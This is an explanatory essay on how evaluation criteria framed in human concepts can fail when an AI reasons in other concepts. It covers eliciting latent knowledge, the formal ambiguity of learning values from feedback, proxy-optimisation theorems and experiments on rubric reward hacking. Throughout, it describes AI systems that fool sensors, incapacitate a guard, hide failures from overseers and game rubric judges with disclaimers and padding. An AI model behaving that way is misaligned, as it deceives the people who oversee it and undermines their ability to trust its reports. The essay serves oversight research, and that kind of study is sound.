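# Whether evaluation criteria stated in human concepts capture what matters when an AI system thinks in other concepts

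## What does it mean to judge a machine's work in human concepts?

People nearly always judge an AI system's work by criteria they can put into words. A firm that buys a customer-service program writes down what a good reply looks like. A laboratory about to release a new model checks it for deception or for readiness to help with a crime. In each case, the overseer is the person or group that assesses the AI system's output or plan, with or without help from other AI systems.

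Overseers use criteria, rubrics, tests and goals, all of which can be illustrated with driving. A criterion is a stated condition for judging something good or bad, such as "the car came to a full stop at the stop sign." A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each marked as met or not met, and the score is the sum of the points earned. A driving examiner's rubric might give three points for the full stop, one for looking in the mirror and five for staying in lane. A test is a set task performed under observation so that somebody can apply the criteria, such as a half-hour drive with the examiner in the passenger seat. A goal is an outcome to be achieved by whatever route the driver chooses, such as "get me to the airport by nine." AI developers use all four, and they use rubrics and goals to train systems as well as to grade them, so a gap in the wording can affect what a system is trained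 to do.

Every goal leaves most of the world unmentioned. A driver told to reach the airport by nine has met the goal even if he drives over a neighbour's flower beds to get there on time. The damage to the flower beds is a side effect, a consequence that the goal's wording neither includes nor rules out. Passengers seldom mention flower beds because a human driver already shares their idea of what a garden is and why people care about it.

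### Ontologies, and how they can differ

Such a stock of ideas is called an ontology. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, and gave it a narrower meaning. *A Study Investigating Typical Concepts and Guidelines for Ontology Building* (2015) collects definitions from the field, including Wielinga and Schreiber's 1993 description of an ontology as a theory of "what entities can exist in the mind of a knowledgeable ...". For judging AI systems, an agent's ontology is the set of concepts (objects, properties, variables) it uses to model the world.

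Two ontologies can differ without causing problems. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) gives the example of Russian, which requires speakers to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue) where English uses just "blue". An English speaker can easily understand the distinction. An ontology mismatch is a more serious difference, in which there is no obvious correspondence between the AI's concepts and the overseer's. Ontology identification is the problem of working out which parts of the AI's model of the world correspond to a given human concept.

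Pierucci and colleagues consider the possibility that a model uses distinctions for which human thought has no adequate concept. They leave it to experiment whether trained models do so. Greater ability does not by itself produce this mismatch because, as they point out, a system may outdo people at familiar tasks, pursue goals that people dislike but can describe, or produce ideas that nobody would have had but everybody can follow, all without using a concept that people are unable to form. Evaluators look for things that have names, such as deception, harmful intent and power seeking, and these categories may cover only part of what goes on inside the model.

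When an AI system plans with concepts that its overseers lack, do criteria written in the overseers' words still capture the consequences the overseers care about? Where they don't, what could make up for what they miss?

### The SmartVault

Much of the discussion goes back to a thought experiment about burglary in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. In the experiment, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving parts that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so she has an AI system do it.

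A learned model takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search then runs through many action sequences, and the vault executes one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

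This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and many of the useful sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. But this is also its weakness. Suppose one sequence ends with the thief locked out and the diamond on its pedestal, another with the diamond in the thief's bag and a fake on the pedestal, and a third with a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera lens. If the fake and the photograph are good enough, all three sequences have the same predicted footage and therefore get the same ratings, so the search does not favour the one that saves the diamond.

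More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat every one. An owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from her own security system is also in an unnecessarily dangerous position. Even sending in a guard to look is not enough in the worst case they consider, where the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

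Yet the missing fact is, in some sense, inside the machine. The predictor could hardly forecast what a camera with a photograph in front of it will show unless its calculation somehow reflected the photograph. For the owner, the diamond's true location is a latent variable, something she infers but does not observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, emphasize that whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Two parties can also share every observation and still differ in what they can infer. In another of their examples, a drone sends all its laser-ranging data to a human who cannot interpret the points, while the drone's software may have a good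 estimate of the size and shape of whatever lies ahead.

Getting a model to report such facts honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short notice announcing the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A reporter trained on people's answers might become a direct translator, which puts the model's own picture of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives whatever answer a person would reach from the visible evidence. The problem remains unsolved in 2026. Friedl and colleagues have proved that feedback on an agent's behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

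### Three ways for a criterion to fail

The owner's criterion, "the diamond is still on its pedestal", is sound. She knows what a diamond is and where the pedestal stands, and lacks only the evidence to tell whether the criterion is met. Criteria can also fail for deeper reasons, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another. Christiano and colleagues do not classify failures under the names used below, but their report contains an example of each.

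In a **missed instance**, the overseer has the relevant concept but cannot tell that it applies. For example, a hospital might instruct its scheduling system that no patient may wait more than four hours in the emergency department, and the system might sign patients out and back in after three hours and fifty minutes. Every nurse knows these patients are still waiting, but the table on the manager's screen doesn't show it. Better evidence solves this problem, whether it comes from audits, more sensors, a second AI system that reads the logs, or honest answers from the system itself.

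Such misses can happen with ordinary technology. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who sets out to fool a coworker watching the vault. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them. The coworker happens to think of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The coworker could have understood the trick if the operator had explained it.

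When a harm has an **unfamiliar cause**, the overseer's existing concepts can describe the harm but can't explain what brings it about. Suppose a system that runs a city's waterworks changes the order in which it flushes the pipes, and three winters later people at the far end of town fall ill because of a regularity in the chemistry of old pipework that no chemist has yet described. The criterion "Nobody falls ill from the water" covers that outcome, but an engineer who checks the plan step by step finds only valves opening and closing. In the SmartVault version, an attack corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous, by exploiting physical principles of transistors that people do not understand.

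Paying closer attention would help the engineer little, because he doesn't know what to look for. One remedy is to teach people the missing science, perhaps with AI assistance, if there is time. Another is to ask only about the outcome, such as whether anyone will fall ill, and not about the cause. Christiano and colleagues favour this restriction to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, which they call narrow elicitation. The overseer then doesn't need to understand the chemistry, but the method still needs a reliable link from the model's concepts to the word "ill", which is the problem of ontology identification.

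An **unfamiliar value** is something that would matter to the overseer on reflection but for which she has no concept yet, which makes it harder to give an example. Suppose the people of a town have never had the thought that a kind of animal can die out for good. They ask a machine for a canal that is quick and cheap to build and hurts nobody. The machine builds it, and the only mussels of their kind in the world are wiped out. Even if the machine had told the townspeople every fact in advance, including that the river would have no mussels afterwards, they would not have cared, though their grandchildren might be appalled.

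Honest answers would not help this town, because nobody there has thought of the question. More facts might not help either, as a LessWrong article titled *ontology identification* illustrates with chimpanzees. Even if we knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain regions and abilities, we would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, because our category of "person" developed around whole human minds and does not settle how to value something that has only some of the parts. Redrawing the category to cover parts is itself a value judgement. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about alien life, whose moral worth people may currently lack the concepts to assess.

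Their own answer is to buy time. AI systems would keep people safe and their options open, and people would leave the hard questions to later, wiser versions of themselves. As the mussels illustrate, this works only for losses that can still be reversed when those wiser people arrive. A different approach would limit the size of a plan's side effects, whether or not anyone can name them.

An overseer cannot tell from a good result whether there is a hidden failure, or what kind it is. The waiting times can be within the limit, the water clear and the canal open whether or not something has gone wrong. She therefore cannot wait for symptoms before choosing a remedy.

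### Three kinds of mismatch

Some differences between the two ontologies are harmless. The vault's predictor may record what occupies each point in space without having an entry for "inside the vault", but a simple calculation from the coordinates shows what is inside. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch in which the translation may be harder to find.

The standard example is an AI that uses a different physics from ours. People think in terms of rigid bodies and flowing liquids while the AI has only atoms and empty space, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI reasons about vibrating strings. The authors find this scenario useful for making up simple examples but do not think it very likely. If it did happen, they expect it would be one of the easier cases, because scientists could trace how the new structures make up the old ones, much as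 they have done before, and the right translation would probably be relatively easy to identify.

*Ontology identification* gives another reason not to dwell on physics. Its running example is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. A discovery about what carbon is ultimately made of could leave that definition unconnected to anything in the AI's model of the world. But the AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds any new physics, and that would cause the same mismatch.

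The AI might also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-range predictions from alien principles about sociology and the spread of ideas, without referring to what any individual believes or prefers. In principle those predictions translate into predictions about individuals, and the system should be good at forecasting what individuals will say. But its main line of reasoning doesn't consider whether anyone will end up miserable, so if an overseer asks about that, a reporter trained on human answers may give the answer a person would have guessed.

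The authors worry most, by far, about a mismatch they call "messy", in which the AI's concepts are neither clearly higher-level nor clearly lower-level than human ones, and may not be anything a person would recognise as abstractions. For example, the model might mix heuristics about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They mostly have in mind models that people lack the language to talk about. As evidence, they cite the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but could not make sense of many others.

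That evidence is thin. A structure that nobody has deciphered may be a familiar concept encoded in an unfamiliar way, and the authors concede that these models plausibly think mostly in human concepts that researchers have yet to locate. They ranked the three mismatches by judgement, not measurement, and five years later Pierucci and colleagues still treat the underlying question as open. If the messy picture is right, though, a model's fluent English is less reassuring than it seems. The sentence "the diamond is safe" could express what the model has computed about the diamond, or only what it has computed about what people say when they see such footage.

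## When does a score in human terms fix what the overseer values?

Suppose the overseer's words cover everything she cares about, and her only difficulty is that she can't see everything relevant. Her scores may still leave part of her values undetermined, and algebra shows which part. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works this out for a developer who wants to learn a person's values from her feedback when that person can no longer be sure what the AI system did. Lang and Forré propose modeling what she believed had happened when she gave the score, and using that model to interpret the score.

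### Two plans for a farm

The model starts from a set of features, which are the things the overseer has concepts for and may care about. Suppose a farm owner asks an AI system to plan the use of her land, and her only features are crop yield and soil contamination. A realistic list would be far longer, but the algebra would be the same.

A course of events ξ is everything that happens when the system carries out a plan. The vector λ(ξ) lists the true strength of each feature in that course of events. Plan A yields 6 units of crop and leaves no contamination in the soil, so its λ is (6, 0). Plan B uses a treatment that raises the yield to 9 units but leaves one unit of contamination, so its λ is (9, 1).

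The owner sees only an observation o, such as the harvest figures and some photographs of the field, and not ξ itself. From o she forms beliefs about the strength of each feature, and ε(o) is the list of these believed strengths, with the same length as λ(ξ). The residue has no colour or smell and nobody tests for it, so her belief about contamination stays at 0 whatever she observes. After plan B, ε(o) is (9, 0).

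A plan's value is a weighted sum of feature strengths. The owner gives yield a weight of +1 and contamination a weight of −10. We get the plan's true value by applying these weights to what happened, and her score by applying them to what she believes happened.

| | True strengths λ | Believed strengths ε | Owner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | (9, 1) | (9, 0) | 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

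She scores plan B 3 points higher, although it is worth 7 less to her. This is a missed instance, because she knows what contaminated soil is and would hate to have it.

The developer has to infer the owner's weights from her scores. Assume that he has unlimited feedback and that she is never careless. If he takes the scores at face value, he pairs the 9 with what really happened under plan B, (9, 1), and the 6 with (6, 0). The only weights that fit are +1 for yield and 0 for contamination, so he concludes that she doesn't mind contaminated soil. If he models her beliefs, he pairs the 9 with what she thought happened, (9, 0). He then learns that yield has a weight of +1 but learns nothing about contamination. This is less than he wanted, but leaving the contamination weight unknown is much safer than wrongly concluding that it is 0.

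### The size of what feedback leaves open

More feedback of the same kind cannot reveal the weight the owner puts on contamination. Each score she gives equals the believed yield minus 10 times the believed contamination, and the believed contamination is always 0. Her scores would be the same if the weight were −1,000 or +50 instead of −10.

Lang and Forré give a general expression for this gap, which they call the ambiguity. The rule E turns a set of weights into scores for all possible observations, and the rule Λ turns the same weights into true values for all possible courses of events. With weights a for yield and c for contamination, E gives the scores 6a and 9a, while Λ gives the true values 6a and 9a + c. No feedback can distinguish two sets of weights that produce the same scores. The difference between two such sets is a set of weights that scores zero on every observation, and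 all such differences form the kernel of E, written ker E. In the farm example, ker E consists of the pairs (0, t), where t can be any number.

One more symbol, V, stands for the weights that the developer regards as possible before he sees any feedback. The ambiguity is then

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

In words, we consider every admissible change in the weights that would not affect the scores, and work out how much it changes the true value of each course of events. For the farm, with V unrestricted, such a change has no effect on plan A's value but shifts plan B's by t. The developer therefore knows that plan A is worth 6, but plan B might be worth −1, 9 or 500. Plan B is better if the weight on contamination is above −3 and worse if it is below, and no harvest figure can help the developer find out which is true.

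Prior knowledge can sometimes determine a weight that feedback can't. Suppose the owner's list also includes contamination of the well, which a laboratory tests for her every month, and the developer is sure that she minds a unit of poison equally in the soil and in the well. V now contains only weights that treat the two alike, so a single bad result from the well is enough to determine the weight on the soil. But if she drinks from the well and cares less about the soil, the assumption is wrong, and the developer can't detect the error from her scores.

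Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero, meaning that all admissible weights that fit the scores also agree on the true value of every course of events. In symbols, ker E ∩ V ⊆ ker Λ. If V is unrestricted, the model is complete exactly when the true strengths of each possible course of events equal some weighted sum of the strengths the owner would believe in after different observations. The farm fails this condition because no weighted sum of (6, 0) and (9, 0) produces the 1 in (9, 1).

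One soil test fixes this, even if it is done on a different field. Suppose the owner reads a laboratory report on a fallow plot, comes to believe that its strengths are (0, 0.2) and scores them −2. Plan B's true strengths, (9, 1), equal (9, 0) plus five times (0, 0.2), so the developer can combine the owner's scores in the same way and get 9 + 5 × (−2) = −1. The developer now knows what plan B is worth to the owner, even though the owner never found out that plan B contaminates anything.

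The report on the fallow plot doesn't have to be right. If the laboratory mixed up the samples and the plot is clean, the owner still believes 0.2 and still gives −2, so her weight can be inferred just as well. An overseer can be wrong about nearly everything and still provide good evidence of her own values, as long as somebody knows what she believed.

That condition is hard to meet. The developer must know ε, which means knowing what went on in the owner's head for each observation. He must also know λ to apply her weights to a new plan. A weight of −10 doesn't help him if he can't tell which treatments contaminate the soil, and if only the AI system can tell, he again faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Completeness therefore determines what the overseer values, but not whether a given plan achieves it.

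Taking scores at face value also shapes the behaviour of the system that trains on them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), whose framework Lang and Forré generalise, treats the case where a person sees only part of what an AI system does. If events fully determine what she sees, the best policy under ordinary training on her feedback is the one that maximises how good things look to her. In one of the paper's examples the system hides its failures, and in another it spends resources to reveal information. On the farm, the system might hide failures by photographing only the healthiest rows, or spend money on an attractive weekly report that the owner could have done without.

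The apparent value and the true value do coincide on average when the person knows the system's policy and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. An owner who knew that the system used the treatment wherever it was expected to produce a bumper harvest would infer a unit of contamination under every bumper harvest without seeing any, so her belief would no longer stay at 0. But she would have to understand how the system chooses its plans, and an overseer facing an ontology mismatch may well be unable to.

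### When the features belong to the machine

A developer could write down two features and a farmer's beliefs about them by hand, but couldn't do the same for a real person judging a capable AI system. Lang and Forré suggest replacing the person's features with a richer set taken from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for general use. Such a model is trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so its internal features plausibly contain human concepts in some form.

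The stand-in has to cover the overseer's ontology, not match it. This means that for any weights the overseer might have on her own features, some weights on the stand-in's features must reproduce both her scores and the true values. One way to guarantee this is a linear ontology translation, a rule Φ that computes each human feature as a weighted sum of the model's features, for both facts and beliefs. If λ̂(ξ) and ε̂(o) are the true and believed strengths in the model's terms, then Φ must turn λ̂(ξ) into λ(ξ) for every course of events ξ, and ε̂(o) into ε(o) for every observation o. Lang and Forré prove that a model with such a translation covers the overseer's ontology, as long as the developer has not excluded the translated weights in advance.

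Suppose the AI system has no feature for contamination. It tracks yield and two other quantities, labelled "persistence" and "leaching" here for convenience, whose average is contamination in the owner's sense. Plan B has a persistence of 1.4 and a leaching of 0.6, which average to 1. The owner's weight of −10 on contamination becomes a weight of −5 on each of the two, and the value is 9 − 7 − 3 = −1, as before. The model thus allows for an unfamiliar cause, since the harm gets exactly the weight the owner would give it even though she could not have followed the system's reasoning about persistence and leaching.

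Translating the owner's beliefs into the model's terms adds no evidence, however. If her belief about contamination never leaves 0, her beliefs in the model's terms also always average to 0, and her scores cannot fix the two weights of −5, just as they could not fix the −10. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. This is because any change in the owner's weights that leaves all her scores the same also does so after translation, and it shifts the true values by the same amount.

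The ambiguity can also grow in the model's terms. After the earlier soil test, the owner believed there were 0.2 units of contamination, and in her ontology her score of −2 fixed plan B's value at −1. If in the model's terms she believed that persistence and leaching were each 0.2, the same score shows that their weights add up to −10, but not how the −10 is divided between them. Plan B is worth −5 if all the weight is on persistence and 3 if it is all on leaching. The developer now needs either the translation between the two ontologies or a second test in which persistence and leaching differ.

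If a covering model turns out to be complete, it leaves no ambiguity in the model it covers, so he can recover the owner's values without anyone having written down her ontology or even the translation. He only has to know that a translation exists. This is the proposal's appeal and also its greatest weakness, because he can't confirm from the feedback that one exists.

A linear translation between concepts can fail when features interact. Suppose a residue harms the soil only if it both stays for years and spreads, so that contamination is persistence multiplied by leaching. No weighted sum of the two features equals their product, so the translation fails unless the model also has a feature for the product. Experiments are needed to determine whether large models represent human concepts as weighted sums of features. Work on natural latents covers the theoretical conditions under which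 two agents' variables must correspond at all.

### Values with no entry on the list

Lang and Forré's definitions place all value in the human's own features, so whatever the translation discards has zero weight. For example, two plans might have the same yield, but one has a persistence of 2 and no leaching, and the other has a leaching of 2 and no persistence. Both average to one unit of contamination, so both lose 10 points. The first ruins the field for the owner's grandchildren, while the second sends the residue into somebody else's river. An owner who came to understand this difference might care about it more than anything else in the plan, but under these definitions the two plans have equal value.

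The town that wiped out its mussels is in the same position. Extinction is not among the townspeople's features, so the canal is worth exactly what they think it is worth, and the ambiguity can be zero even as the last mussels die. The completeness guarantee applies only to values people can already express. It covers instances they missed and, through the translation, unfamiliar causes, but not unfamiliar values.

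Extending the list to everything that people would care about on reflection would let a theorist describe the loss, but it wouldn't help anybody infer the loss from feedback. It's unclear what it would mean for the townspeople to have a belief about extinction before they have the concept. The natural choice is to set the believed strength to 0 after every observation. Like contamination on the farm, extinction then has some weight, possibly an enormous one, but will never affect a score.

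### What an optimiser does with an incomplete score

An incomplete score may still be a decent guide if nobody optimizes for it too strongly. The farm owner's score amounts to crop yield alone, and among ordinary farms a high yield may well accompany good management. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a machine pursues such a score for as long as it can.

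In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each measured so that more is better. Soil contamination, for example, would be measured as clean soil. The machine's score depends on only J < L of these attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with each attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute therefore means less of another. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually raises its score as high as it can go. The person knows nothing else about how the machine behaves.

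Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model keeps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

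Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the score, revenue plus engagement, is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. At 7, 7, 1 and 1, the total has fallen back to 16. The score reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, in their example, every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen eventually leads to a loss.

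If the process settles, every attribute the score omits must be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could still give up a little of it to gain a little more of an attribute the score includes.

In the recommendation example the loss is modest because diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for every level of value u, however low, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute left out of the score can fall far enough. When both hold, optimisation pushes the value to the person below any such u, whichever attributes the designers put into the score and whatever method the machine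 uses.

The proof starts from the highest-scoring possible state worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Slightly reducing an unmentioned attribute in that state frees resources to slightly increase a mentioned one, which gives another possible state with a higher score. This new state must be worth less than u, because no possible state worth at least u scores higher than the first. A machine that keeps raising its score as far as possible must therefore eventually exceed every score available in states worth at least u, and end up in a state worth less than u.

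The theorem also holds in the other direction. If compactness fails, a machine could drive some incomplete score to its limit while the person's true value keeps returning to an acceptable level. In the farm example, if yield and clean soil trade off at a constant rate, the harm depends on which of them the designer leaves out of the score. Plans A and B both fit a rule by which yield rises three units for each unit of clean soil lost. At that rate, the next steps are (12, 2), worth −8, and (15, 3), worth −15, and each further step lowers the value to the owner by another 7 points. Maximizing yield alone is therefore ruinous. Maximizing clean soil alone reverses the trade, giving up 3 points of yield for 10 points of soil at each step, which benefits the owner for as long as the soil can improve.

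Diminishing returns make every omission dangerous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase would take. Compactness holds if, among other conditions, each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. As the website's revenue grows, each further unit is worth less, while the well-being sacrificed for it becomes scarcer and more valuable. Much of what people value seems to work like this, although nobody has measured it for the kinds of plans a very capable system might produce.

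For value to fall "arbitrarily low", its scale must also have no lower bound. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar problem, in which an agent optimises a substitute for a true reward that is too complex to write down, but it keeps the true reward between −1 and 1. The worst case on that scale is a very bad outcome rather than an endless decline, which is probably the more natural way to think about a ruined farm.

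Mentioning every attribute would not be enough if the score also rewarded something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which a system can earn a large reward M by reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A mistaken score adds a small reward for a state that is merely useful on the way to the goal. By staying in that state forever, the system collects M/20 on average, which is more than it could average by pursuing the goal, so it never pursues it.

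### When an omission does little harm

Several things can stop the decline. The omitted attributes may be unable to fall far, as on the website. Someone may stop the machine early, while the changes are still improvements. The score may also level off. The theorem assumes a score that always rises when a mentioned attribute does, but a score for "at least 6 units of crop" stops rising at 6 units. A machine could satisfy it with plan A, and going further would not raise its score. Written rubrics often have caps of this kind, and experiments are needed to find out what they leave out in practice.

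*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes keeping the system close to a policy that people already trust. If the score and the true reward are correlated under that policy, the true reward rises by at least the gain in score minus a penalty for straying from the policy. This guarantee may be of little practical use, because the guaranteed gain cannot rise above zero when the only improvements lie in actions the trusted policy never takes. Optimising the guaranteed gain would still prevent the system from gaming the score, but those untried actions are presumably where a planner with unfamiliar concepts would be useful.

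Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One requires the machine to leave every attribute the score omits exactly as it found it. Any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a gain in true value, because nothing else has changed. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a machine avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy lets the person revise the score at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Revision doesn't help if the machine might do anything, because it could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain in score before the first revision. The only safe move would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which disturbs an unmentioned attribute only where this raises the score. The person should then put into the score the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities.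 For small enough changes, any increase in the score is a true improvement, and she can repeat the procedure as long as the machine changes things slowly relative to how often she revises the score.

This rule would have worked well on the website. At the start, revenue and engagement are scarce and have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' score is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If they had overshot to 7, 7, 1 and 1, they should then have rewarded diversity and well-being. The person can do better still by combining both remedies. If she repeatedly lets the machine raise the most sensitive attribute by lowering the least sensitive one, with everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

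But the designers in this scheme observe the true state of all the attributes, including those outside the score, and the farm owner doesn't. At a rate of three units of yield for one of clean soil, yield has a sensitivity of 3 and clean soil a sensitivity of 10, so if she could score only one attribute, she should choose clean soil. Every season, though, the field seems clean to her and the harvest could be larger, so she keeps scoring yield.

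## What do written rubrics leave out in practice?

A written rubric seems to have two safeguards that the farm owner's score lacked. Its writers can list as many qualities as they can think of, and its score has a maximum, which an answer reaches by meeting every criterion. Developers now use rubrics to train language models on questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show what happens to the qualities that the writers forgot or mentioned only briefly.

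### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to treat a small burn from a frying pan. The rubric gives an answer 5 points for telling her to hold the burn under cool running water, 3 for telling her to cover it loosely and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides yes or no on each criterion. The reward R is the points earned as a fraction of the points available:

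R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each g is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no.

A two-sentence answer about the water and the dressing scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A two-page answer that covers all three points scores 1, even if it also recommends toothpaste. An answer that mentions only the dressing and the doctor scores 0.5, the same as one that mentions only the water, although the water matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes one kind of gaming to the fact that, in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one.

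A rubric can also contain penalties, which in one common version give points to an answer for avoiding a fault. If the rubric's writers add 4 points for not recommending household remedies, the short answer scores (8 + 4)/14, or about 0.86, and the long one scores 10/14, or about 0.71. The better answer now scores higher, but only because someone anticipated the problem of household remedies.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, eight or sixteen in most of these experiments. The usual algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Because the average is subtracted, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so the model can keep changing after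 it has met nearly all the criteria.

### Criteria that only the judge thinks are met

A high score can be wrong because the judge misapplied the rubric or because the rubric omitted something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies, not used in training, then graded the answers.

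Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three outside models. With the cheap judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes were ordinary: accepting half of a two-part criterion, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or settling for the right topic where the criterion called for a precise statement. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the cheap judge's mistakes to a similar extent when trained with it.

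These are missed instances, since the criterion is sound and only its application fails. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked such a failure while training Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs twenty times as much, both graded answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had merely been too generous, its scores would have been higher throughout, but that could not have made Sonnet's fall.

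The model's score from the stronger judge on science questions dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The model was still getting worse over the last 200 steps, even though it was earning about 95% of the available reward on its science training questions and 98% on the medical ones.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, ignoring the same ones for every answer in a group, so that no trick raises the score every time. When they dropped about half, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science questions. The best score reached during training hardly changed. Dropping criteria slowed the decline after that peak, but the science score still fell 16.4 points. Another method, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the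 answers in a group, did worse on the medical questions than no remedy, perhaps because those were the criteria the model was learning to game.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

A better judge does not help with qualities the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three outside models compare answers from the medical model trained with the better judge with those from the original, untrained version. The outside models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

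To find out why, the researchers had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of a fault carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither description. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the presence criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

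The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts that a good answer about burns should contain, but not every way in which an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly off the point. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, also put more weight on presence (76.1%) than on absence (22.5%). Language models wrote the rubrics in this collection, which may partly explain why its figure is higher, at 90.2%.

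The omitted qualities declined much as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but the experiment doesn't prove that the omissions caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and ran each configuration only once. Their outside judges are also models, although these agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another in comparable studies. The researchers also gave the judges that worked without the rubric five broad criteria in place of 26 narrow ones: completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. They told these judges to pay special attention to false claims.

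A quality can decline during training even when the rubric mentions it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat questions into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained Qwen3-4B, the total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Within that group, the model met fewer and fewer of the criteria about conciseness, which make up a third of the group's weight. The total is a weighted average of the groups, so it can still rise when the model loses points in a low-weight group, if the model gains points in a high-weight one.

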